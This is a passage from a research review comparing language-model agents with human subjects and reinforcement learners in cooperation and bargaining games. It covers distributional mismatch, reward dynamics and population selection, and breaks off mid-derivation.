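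When given sample answers, the models mostly copied them. GPT-3.5 averaged 17.8 after three examples of 18, 19 and 20, and answered 14 every time after examples of 11, 12 and 13. Only the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave answers statistically indistinguishable from people's. But Gao and colleagues had trained it on 108 answers built to match the distribution they then tested it against, so its success is little evidence of how it would do in other games. Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on a much larger set of human choices, still scored 0.20.

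### How the models differ from people

GPT-4's 1,000 identical requests are an extreme case of too little variation between "subjects". *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) looked for the same problem in an auction. In each of 60 rounds, each subject acted as a seller and set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept. If the highest bid reached the reserve, the winner paid the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. The researchers gave each model 40 profiles of real participants, with details such as age, gender and field of study.

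| | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 5.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 1.43 |

Measured by entropy, or unpredictability, people's prices were as varied as an even choice among about 34 prices, compared with about eight for the Claude models and three for GPT-4o. The models' choices were also very stable. When Feng and colleagues reran the whole experiment, the new sequences correlated with the old ones at above 0.99. Showing the models real sellers' records narrowed the gap with people but didn't close it.

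Personas didn't produce human variety in the dictator game either. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma ran 10,000 games with each of ten models, GPT-4o and nine open models. Every game had a new persona with a random age, income, occupation, personality type and other traits. In Engel's survey, about 17% of people give half, 5% give everything, and the other givers spread over the remaining amounts. Most of the models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half. Ma had to discard many games because the model got the arithmetic wrong. Llama 3.1 70B passed this check in 96% of games but the smallest Qwen model in only 5%, so some results rest on far fewer decisions than others.

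Models can also get the averages wrong, both in how they play and in what they expect of people. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions from 94 standard dictator games and asked it to predict what people would do. It predicted an average gift of 42%, but people had given 31%. Its main error was predicting that 22% of dictators would give everything away, when 8.5% did. It correctly predicted that fewer people would give if they could also take money. An agent with such expectations might trust a stranger because it overestimates the stranger's generosity rather than because it is generous itself.

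A broader test covers effects as well as averages. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 human experiments and ran them on ten models, with 6,588 simulated participants for each version of the prompt. They scored 45 hypotheses that later human research had supported, such as that people offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game. For a simple yes-or-no hypothesis, the score is the probability that the human and simulated data lead to the same conclusion:

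agreement = πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ)

Here πₕ is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and πₐ is the probability given the model's answers. If the human data make an effect 95% likely and the model's answers make it 10% likely, agreement is 0.14.

About a quarter of the scores were above 0.9, but 31% were below 0.1. When people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect, and overestimates were more common than underestimates. Some of the overestimates may occur because the model's answers vary too little. Researchers often standardise an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread within them, so a model whose answers vary a third as much as people's will triple the standardised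 effect even if the raw difference is correct.

The four studies of strategic games, which include the trust, ultimatum and dictator games, are the most relevant to cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.21 and 0.32 on them, depending on the prompt, and DeepSeek V3.2 between 0.21 and 0.25. GPT-5 Nano did much better with most prompts, reaching 0.65. Fuller personas didn't reliably help. When Liu and colleagues added a life story to Gemini 3 Flash's persona, its score for individual judgement rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but its score for strategic games fell from 0.45 to 0.20.

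*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found better agreement between models and people in a non-financial task. It compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some of whom saw an AI credibility label. People rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher than those that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and zero for Llama 3.2. The labels raised ratings among people and all three models, but they explained about 0.3% of the variation among people, 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 17% for Llama. A researcher who used Llama in place of people would have correctly concluded that the labels affect ratings, but would have greatly overestimated the size of the effect.

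Rewording can change a model's behaviour even when the rules stay the same. In the 11–20 game, GPT-3.5 requested an average of 15.5 shekels with English instructions and 18.1 with German ones. An experimenter who ran only one version would have taken the average from that version to reflect the model's usual level of reasoning.

Remembering published experiments can make a model look more like people than it is. Gao and colleagues asked models to recite the instructions of two games. For the beauty contest, in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the models succeeded in 75–100% of attempts. For the less familiar 11–20 game, no model exceeded 3%. Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Models reasoned less deeply in the 11–20 game, which suggests that memory had helped them in the beauty contest. This evidence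 is indirect, since a model may have learned from a text that it can't recite.

Finally, a model can give a humanlike answer for reasons that people wouldn't have. Some people ask for 20 in the 11–20 game because it is safe. Claude 3 Opus sometimes gave this reason, but at other times it wrongly explained that it would earn the bonus if the other player asked for 19. GPT-4 explained that it chose 19 because it disliked losses, yet it also chose 19 in the costless version, where going lower carried no further loss. These explanations are weak evidence of why the models made their choices, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate.

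Ma examined process by checking whether the traits that predict giving among people also predict it among the personas that models play. GPT-4o did not match the human pattern on any of the demographic traits. Personas with higher incomes gave more when Gemma or Llama played them and less when Phi or Qwen did. Model size didn't explain the differences. The largest Llama model matched the human pattern on personality, but in the second largest, introverted personas gave more, which is the reverse of the human finding. The human benchmark is Ma's summary of earlier studies, and Ma concedes that treating it as the truth is open to debate. Even so, the models' results conflict, so they can't all be right about people.

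Part of the problem may be that models misunderstand the task. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated three human experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In a simple task about demand for a product, explaining the experimental design explicitly was enough to make the models behave like people. In a purchasing game and a crowdfunding game, where players must work out what others' actions reveal, the models also needed guidance on how to reason. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model can reason coherently while misunderstanding the task. Better reasoning reduced the need for guidance but did not reduce the need for a clear description of the task.

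### Learning about people and forecasting models

All five failures count against using models to learn about people. A researcher who wants to know how people would react to a new rule but has no human data can't tell which of the model's answers to correct, so the model has to match people closely without correction.

Using human data to forecast a model requires less. The forecaster has to rely on some record or theory, and human data are the best choice if their errors are smaller than those of the alternatives. If people's average is h, the alternative predicts n and the agent's actual average is a, human data win whenever

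|a − h| < |a − n|

In the dictator game, people give 28% and a trained independent learner gives nothing, so human data are the better predictor for any language agent that gives more than 14%. All eight models that Li and Shirado tested gave at least 28%. Most were more generous than people, which would disqualify them as substitutes for human subjects, but human data still predicted their giving better than the trained learner did.

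Xie and colleagues' trust game results show that human data can help forecast GPT-4's behavior even where GPT-4 is a poor substitute for human subjects. GPT-4 sent $0.90 more than people when the receiver could return money and $2.70 more when the receiver couldn't. Both sent less in the second case, but people reduced the amount by $2.40 and GPT-4 by only $0.60. Someone using GPT-4 to study people would therefore put the effect of a possible return at a quarter of its true size. Someone using human data to forecast the amounts GPT-4 sent would be off by only $0.90 and $2.70, while a forecast that a selfish player sends nothing would be off by more than $6 in both cases. Human data would also correctly predict that GPT-4 sends less when no return is possible, but would overstate the drop by $1.80, whereas a forecast of no change would miss by only $0.60.

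A difference between a model's average and the human average therefore counts against the human forecast only when it brings the model closer to an alternative forecast. Too little variation is more of a problem, because a human forecast of 20–50% cooperation can't be right about a model that always does the same thing. The middle of that range, 35%, is 65 points too low for a model that always cooperates, and the equilibrium forecast of 0% is 100 points too low. For a model that always defects, as many newer ones do in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the human forecast is 35 points too high and the equilibrium forecast is right.

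Human data sometimes predict uniform play better than equilibrium theory does, however. In the 11–20 game, 12% of human subjects asked for 19 in the basic version, 47% in the cycle version and 40% in the costless version. The equilibrium probabilities are 10%, 10% and 15%. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time in all three versions. Although the experiment showed GPT-4 to be a poor substitute for people, the human data still predicted its choices better than equilibrium theory did in every version. The advantage was small overall, and smallest in the basic game.

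The auction gives a similar result. A seller who wants to maximise expected profit should set the reserve price r so that

r = [1 − F(r)]/f(r)

where F(r) is the probability that a bidder values the item at r or less and f is the corresponding density. The experiment used two distributions of values, F = (v/100)^(1/3) and F = (v/100)³, for which the best reserves are about 42 and 63. The models' averages of 16 to 23 were below both, and nearer to people's 27. Human data again predicted the level better than optimal play did, but they greatly overstated the spread.

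Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. If a translation can move the average request by 2.6 shekels, a forecaster who knows the game but not the prompt may be wrong by that much, regardless of the human data. Forecasts based only on payoffs have the same weakness, since they predict that rewording has no effect. Forecasters can address this by using human data from experiments with similar wording and widening the forecast range when the wording is unfamiliar.

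Human results can still predict a model's behaviour in a game it remembers. For example, if a model recalls how much people gave in published dictator games and gives the same amount, the human data predict its choice correctly. But that match doesn't justify predictions about new situations, where there may be no human result to recall. Recall could also make equilibrium theory look too accurate, if a model defects in the textbook prisoner's dilemma but wouldn't in an unfamiliar one. It is also unclear whether behaviour in any of these games carries over to real tasks.

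When a model makes the same choice as people through a different process, human data can fail to predict how the model will respond to changed conditions. If Claude 3 Opus asks for 20 because it has misread the bonus rule, a clearer explanation of the rule might change its request, while people who ask for 20 because it is safe would have no reason to change theirs. A forecast based on human data would then correctly predict the model's request in the original game but miss the effect of the explanation. Ma's results suggest the same caution about personas, since human data on who gives more would often have predicted the wrong direction for a persona's effect on giving.

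### What the defenders say

Defenders of silicon subjects reply that critics often test models with the wrong instructions. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) returned to the 11–20 game with GPT-4o. Without special instructions, the model asked for 19 in 87% of runs. They wrote prompts that described different levels of reasoning and found the mixture that best matched Arad and Rubinstein's students. In that mixture, about 47% of the agents varied between levels 1 and 3, 34% varied between levels 0 and 5, and most of the rest picked low numbers at random or took the safe 20.

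The mixture could just memorise one set of answers, as the fine-tuned GPT-4o may have done. For comparison, Manning and Horton also built a set of agents that each always picked a fixed number. These agents matched the human answers in the basic game perfectly but did worse than uninstructed GPT-4o in the cycle and costless versions. The agents with levels of reasoning did much better than uninstructed GPT-4o in both versions, even though they had been fitted only to the basic game. Mixtures of historical figures or Myers–Briggs personality types hardly improved the match even in the basic game.

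Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 new games, some cooperative and some purely competitive, and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500. In the average game, the agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. Almost none of these games can have been in the training data, so recall is unlikely to explain the result. This is the strongest answer to Gao and colleagues, but it applies only to models that researchers have carefully instructed. Judging by the two ratios, the Nash equilibrium also predicted people's choices slightly better than uninstructed GPT-4o did.

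According to Hoq and Weninger, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects in dozens of psychological experiments, well above the success rate in Liu and colleagues' 12 studies. It reproduced only 46–63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions matter for cooperation because the effect of an incentive often depends on the partner or the setting.

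In a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues defend social simulations with language models as "a promising research method". Kong and colleagues cite them on the method's scale and low cost, which let researchers try far more versions of an experiment than they could afford with people. That is a good reason to use models for pilot studies, where the human experiment that follows can catch a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the models' answers are accurate enough to replace the human experiment.

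None of these replies directly addresses how well human data predict models' behavior, because the defenders want to predict people. But Manning and Horton's 1,500 games could be used to test this. For each game, there are people's choices, an equilibrium, and the choices GPT-4o made without special instructions. These data could show whether people's choices or the equilibrium better predicts what GPT-4o does in games it has almost certainly never seen.

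## Repeated games and groups

People usually contribute less to a public good in later rounds, and independent learners contribute less as they train. Language agents often settle on an amount in the first round and keep contributing it, sometimes even when the contribution can no longer help anyone. Some do adapt, and in the newest experiments they mostly became more self-interested. A population can also become more self-interested if users copy the agents that earn most, even though no model's weights change.

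### Two players

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games against one another and against simple scripts. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. The prompt included the number of rounds, so in equilibrium both players defect in all ten.

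GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a copy of itself and with a script that never defected, though constant defection against the script would have earned it 100 points instead of 80. Once the other player defected, GPT-4 never cooperated again, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. When a script defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in those nine and earned 90 points. It would have earned only 72 by forgiving the script at once.

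Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 both unforgiving and selfish. It was certainly unforgiving, but a selfish player would have exploited the script that always cooperated, at least in the last round. GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. People often cooperate more when they are likely to meet again, and equilibrium theory also predicts different play when the end is uncertain, so neither human data nor theory predicted GPT-4's behavior well here. Human data better predicted the effect of one change in wording. People forgive more readily when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, and GPT-4 began cooperating again after being told the same thing.

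The researchers also had 195 people play two games against GPT-4, for ten rounds each. Some faced the ordinary model, and others a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, making the model predict first slightly increased mutual cooperation but left people's scores about the same.

In the "battle of the sexes", two players want to choose the same option but each has a different favourite. If their choices match, the player whose favourite it is gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even against a script that alternated and whose moves it could predict correctly from the fifth round. It earned 50 points over ten rounds, when taking turns would have earned 85. Human data would have wrongly predicted turn-taking, but so would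 any theory in which GPT-4 pursued its own payoff. A version of GPT-4 that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own did take turns, coordinated better with people, and more often passed for a person.

Some models were far more forgiving than GPT-4. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had models play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that defected at random, at different rates. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cooperated more than people typically do, and they rarely retaliated if the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 behaved more like people, exploiting any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

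These opponents ignored what the model did, so cooperating could not make them more cooperative, and defecting earned more in every round. A reinforcement learner trained against them would have learned to defect. The two forgiving models were further from that prediction than people were. Some of this forgiveness may just be a failure to react. In the experiments by Akata and colleagues, Llama 2 cooperated in all ten rounds with every opponent, including a script that always defected.

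### Rewarding and punishing in a public goods game

Reciprocity is harder in larger groups because a player can't withhold a public good from one free-rider. Human groups often deal with this by punishing free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether language agents do the same, by adapting an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006.

In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each choose one of two institutions and decide how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to its fund. The game multiplies each fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the institution's members. In one of the institutions, members then receive 20 more tokens, which they can keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gives another member one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from another member. If everyone joins this institution and spends nothing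 on sanctions, each earns 52 tokens per round when all contribute everything, compared with 40 when nobody contributes. The prompts don't give the models a goal.

| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | Nearly 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
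| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed almost exactly as much as people did, and three of the four models without built-in reasoning chose the sanctioning institution nearly every time. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost exclusively rewarded. A forecast from human data would have been right about which institution these agents chose and roughly right about how much they contributed, but wrong about whether they mostly punished or rewarded.

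People also changed over the rounds, and many who at first preferred the institution without sanctions later moved to the one with them. The models followed four courses, so no single forecast can cover them all. Some kept cooperation high, some moved back and forth, some declined gradually, and some stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened.

The o1 models' contributions were mostly either high or low, which their averages don't show. For o1-preview, 44% of contributions were at least 15 tokens and 51% were 5 or fewer, so very few were close to its average of 9.2. Copies of one model in the same game can evidently end up in quite different roles.

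The paper attributes the lower cooperation to reasoning. The comparison between model families supports this, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer. It also earned less, averaging 37 tokens per round at the highest reasoning setting, below the 40 that a group of complete free-riders would have earned. Punishment probably explains the low earnings, since each punishment token costs the punisher and the target four tokens in total.

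### A fixed contribution whatever the risk

In a collective-risk dilemma, unlike in the public goods game, the best choice depends on the stakes, so researchers can use it to test whether agents respond to them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses a version in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they privately put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool and then see what everyone gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, each loses everything with probability p.

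Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 units, or 2 per round, and leaves each with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40(1 − p) on average. These payoffs are equal when p is one half, so the group does best by contributing nothing when p is lower and by reaching the target exactly when p is higher. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium whenever p is below 1, because no player can reach the target alone.

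People respond to the risk. In the original experiment with these rules, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 0.9, and none did when it was 0.1. The new study tested five models of the kind a company might deploy in large numbers. It ran each model in groups of six copies at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level, and their average contribution was almost the same at risks below 0.5 as at risks above it.

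At zero risk, players have nothing to protect, so contributing only costs them money and helps nobody else. The table shows what the models did in this case, first with the ordinary prompt and then when they were told that only the player's own cash mattered.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk, ordinary prompt | Contribution at zero risk, selfish goal | Groups that reached the target, all risk levels |
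|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Four models contributed to preventing a disaster even when its risk was zero, which neither caution nor concern for the group can explain. The ordinary prompt told players that the group "must" reach the target, but replacing this with neutral wording made little difference. Stating the selfish goal had a larger effect, though mainly at zero risk. With that goal stated, Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units when the risk was only 10%, and only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from a low contribution at low risk (7.7 units) to an equal share at high risk (20.1 units).

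A failure to understand the payoffs doesn't fully explain it either. In separate calls, the researchers asked which strategy would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed.

Qwen's players usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, leaving the pool short of the target at about 108. Suppose p is 0.9 and one last payment of 2 would complete the target. A player who pays keeps 20 units for certain, while a player who refuses has a 10% chance of keeping 22, so even a selfish player should pay. Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' equal shares were enough, so it seems to have responded to the round number.

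This differs from human contributions, which decline gradually, and from the play of a trained learner, which would respond to whether the last payment affected its reward.

The models responded more to their partners than to risk. In games with one model and five scripted players, the partners' behaviour explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The risk level, including its interaction with the partners, explained at most 5%. If a player always chose the best reply, risk would explain half of the variation. The models chose the best reply in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it was the equal split, which they tended to choose anyway.

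Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less as the number of generous Grok players in their group rose from one to five, whereas conditional cooperators contribute more when others do. GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions fell to 10.5 units. This isn't strong evidence against using human data to predict how language agents cooperate, because the pool in this game has a limit, unlike in an ordinary public goods game. Generous partners fill it sooner, which makes further contributions pointless.

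The habit of contributing an equal share was also less reliable when groups mixed models. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

### Shared resources in simulations and gridworlds

Agents that take from a shared resource have done worse. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which copies of a model repeatedly decide how much to harvest from a resource and can talk to one another. All but the most powerful models failed to harvest sustainably, and even the best one sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents had to communicate to succeed.

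One possible explanation is that the agents couldn't foresee the effect of everyone's harvest. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* that researchers can test this in the simulation by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the stock will shrink next month if everybody takes more than a given amount. If lack of foresight were the whole problem, newer models should do much better.

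*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in modified versions of Cleanup and Harvest, the gridworlds in which Hughes and colleagues found that self-interested reinforcement learners failed to reach good outcomes for the group. The setting makes this the closest comparison yet between language agents and MARL. However, Guo and colleagues ran no trained learners, and they describe training learners that can adapt to the new versions' hidden rules as an open challenge. Their only benchmark without a language model was a script that ate apples as soon as it could, used only in Harvest. The comparison with MARL therefore has to rely on the pattern of behaviour, since scores from the older gridworlds don't carry over.

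Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. They can't communicate, and according to the prompt, only their own apples, or the points from them, count towards their score. Each agent keeps notes, rewrites them after every trial and carries them into the next. In Cleanup, agents have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. In Harvest, they have to discover how many points each colour of apple is worth at each stage of ripeness and how this affects regrowth. The prompt does include the fact that a patch eaten bare won't regrow during that trial.

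To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculate

effective number of cleaners = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste that the team clears. If all five clean equally the result is 5, and if two do half each it is 2. For every model except the smallest, which was still learning to use the tools, the number tended to fall over the five trials. Specialisation could produce such a fall without any free-riding, so the researchers also counted the total waste cleared. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept cleaning at a high rate and their returns held up. Both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the larger Qwen model cleaned less in later trials and earned less.

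The notes suggest how free-riding spread. After the second trial, one GPT-6 Luna agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. A teammate had cleared 49 cells and eaten no apples. The first agent concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". This reasoning closely resembles the payoff learning that Burton-Chellew and West found in people, and a reinforcement learner would also move toward whatever had earned it apples. Both reference classes predict the change, although the language agents needed only a few trials and no weight updates.

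In Harvest, every team ate the orchard bare before the end of every trial. Claude's orchards lasted by far the longest. They lasted longest in the second trial, after at least one agent had noted that it should never take the last three apples of a patch, and ran out sooner after that. From the third trial, almost all of the Claude agents concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile because others stripped the trees. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". That sounds more like a disappointed conditional cooperator than a player who has learned that restraint is a disadvantage in itself.

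Claude averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Some of this lead came from better timing. Claude ate 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage, compared with 35% to 52% for the other models. So its higher score overstates its advantage in conserving the orchard.

Mixed teams, with one agent from each of five models, produced opposite results in the two games. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, writing in one note, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The orchard disappeared as quickly as it had with the other models.

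Claude's cleaning isn't necessarily altruistic. Guo and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna with instructions to care either about the group or only about itself, and compared the returns. In Harvest, the selfish agents earned more, however many of their teammates cared about the group. In Cleanup, an agent with four selfish teammates earned more if it cared about the group than if it was selfish too, because no apples grow unless someone cleans the river. A selfish agent that expects nobody else to clean may therefore do best by cleaning the river itself.

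The depleted orchards count somewhat in favour of MARL. The learners trained by Perolat and colleagues went through a similar collapse, which people in comparable games often avoided. The language agents had a beam like the one that eventually helped those learners recover, and some used it, but it didn't save any orchard. The agents had only five trials to work out how to use it, whereas the learners needed about 1,500 episodes. With three maps per game, the results are better evidence of broad patterns than of small differences between models.

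### Selection without training

All these agents kept the same weights while they played. Cooperation can still rise or fall across a population when users copy the agents that earn more, a process called payoff-biased imitation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this process on a larger scale than earlier experiments with language models had.

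The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write a strategy for a 20-round game and then turn it into code. Each model wrote 512 strategies per game with a "Collective" attitude, where the prompt used a word such as "altruistic", and 512 with a "Selfish" one. The code plays the game and can respond to what other players do, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256 players without calling a model in every round.

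The simulated population consists of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, their agents play several games in random groups. Each user i then looks at one random user j and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

P(i copies j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)])

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible payoff and 1 is the highest. The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying, and the researchers set it to 1. If the payoffs are equal, the probability of copying is 50%. A user who copies gets a new strategy from the set for the copied model and attitude. Users also change at random at a low rate, so every option remains possible.

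The public goods game doubles the contributions and shares them equally. In a group of 64, suppose some agents always contribute and others never do. Free-riders earn about 0.33 more on the scaled measure, so a contributor who meets a free-rider copies them with probability 58%, while a free-rider copies a contributor with probability 42%. If x is the share of free-riders, it changes in each generation by about

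0.16 × x(1 − x)

This has the same form as the replicator equation. On average, free-riders would grow from 1% to 99% of the population in fewer than 60 generations, and the simulations ran for 2,000.

Selection can reproduce what happens in MARL without training any model on reward. An independent learner becomes more likely to repeat actions that have earned it more. Under payoff-biased imitation, strategies that have earned their users more become more common in the population. In both cases, the benefit a player brings to others doesn't count in its favour. Fewer and fewer users will ask for cooperative strategies, though a model may keep writing them on request.

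In the next table, welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest. The figures are averages over the last 100 generations.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

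Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. If half the users choose the Collective attitude, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only Collective agents, while a random group of 64 almost never will. Groups made up only of Collective agents can do well enough for others to copy their members.

Larger groups also weakened the incentive to contribute in the public goods game. Because the multiplier stayed at 2, each contributed token returned half a token to its owner in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A smaller return per token lowers human contributions as well. The collapse in this game therefore comes partly from the lower return, not only from the number of players.

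The models' strategies also affected welfare. When the researchers mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model without selection, Gemini's groups did well in the public goods game even if every member was Selfish, while GPT's all-Selfish groups came close to the lowest possible welfare. In the shared-resource game, Gemini did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even its all-Collective groups reached only half of the possible welfare, which a test in a small group would not have shown.

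Selection can favour cooperation when agents can respond to particular partners. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), an earlier study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for 1,000-round games. Against a cooperative opponent, cooperative strategies earned 3.00 per round and aggressive ones 2.09, because the cooperative strategies retaliated against defection. Against an aggressive opponent, aggressive strategies earned 1.81 and cooperative ones 1.55. With those payoffs, imitation could spread whichever attitude was already common. After GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its strategies, cooperative ones earned more against both kinds of opponent. *CoopEval* likewise found that selection increased cooperation when the same partners kept meeting.

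Reputation can also support cooperation, but it depends on the model. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a donor game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and a randomly chosen partner receives twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so a donor can gain only if others later reward it for having been generous. In theory, helping only those with a good record can resist simple free-riders if

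q × b > c

where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit to the recipient and q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. Since the game doubles every gift, q has to exceed one half. Donors in the experiment always saw some of the recipient's past behaviour.

In each generation, twelve copies of a model played 12 rounds. The six with the most resources survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders, and cooperation rose. GPT-4o agents became less trusting and cooperation fell, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable increase. All three populations had the same payoffs and the same instruction to maximise their final resources, so payoffs alone couldn't have predicted which would cooperate. Results also varied between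 runs of the same model.

Selection may not account for all of this change. If Claude tends to write a more cooperative strategy after reading any earlier ones, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to separate the two effects. It also hides the market's rules from the agents so that they can't plan around them.

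Population size can matter separately from group size. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* applied a similar copying rule to its five models while keeping six players in every game. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least relative to the others. Players in the same group face the same risk, so whoever contributes less than the others always earns more, even if the shortfall makes the group fail. With a risk of 90%, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random.

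With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk but still favoured Qwen at low risk. The switch to Gemini came once the population had just seven or eight members. In a larger population, an agent that ruins its own group also competes with agents whose groups succeeded. Forecasting the effect of selection therefore requires knowing whom users compare themselves with, as well as how many agents share each task.

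## Training language models on game rewards or on human choices

Copying the highest-earning agents changes which models people use without changing the models themselves. Training changes a model's weights, which allows a more direct test of the two reference classes. Researchers can train a language model on a game's payoffs, as in MARL, or on records of human choices, and then see which body of research better predicts how it plays.

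### How reward changes a cooperative model

Take a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the exploited cooperator gets 0. If a model cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the model earns on average

V = 1 + 2q − p

Defecting therefore pays 1 point more whatever the partner does. A language model computes a score for each possible answer, and the gap between its scores for cooperating and defecting, the logit z, determines p through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training on reward shifts z in proportion to the gradient

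dV/dz = −p(1 − p)

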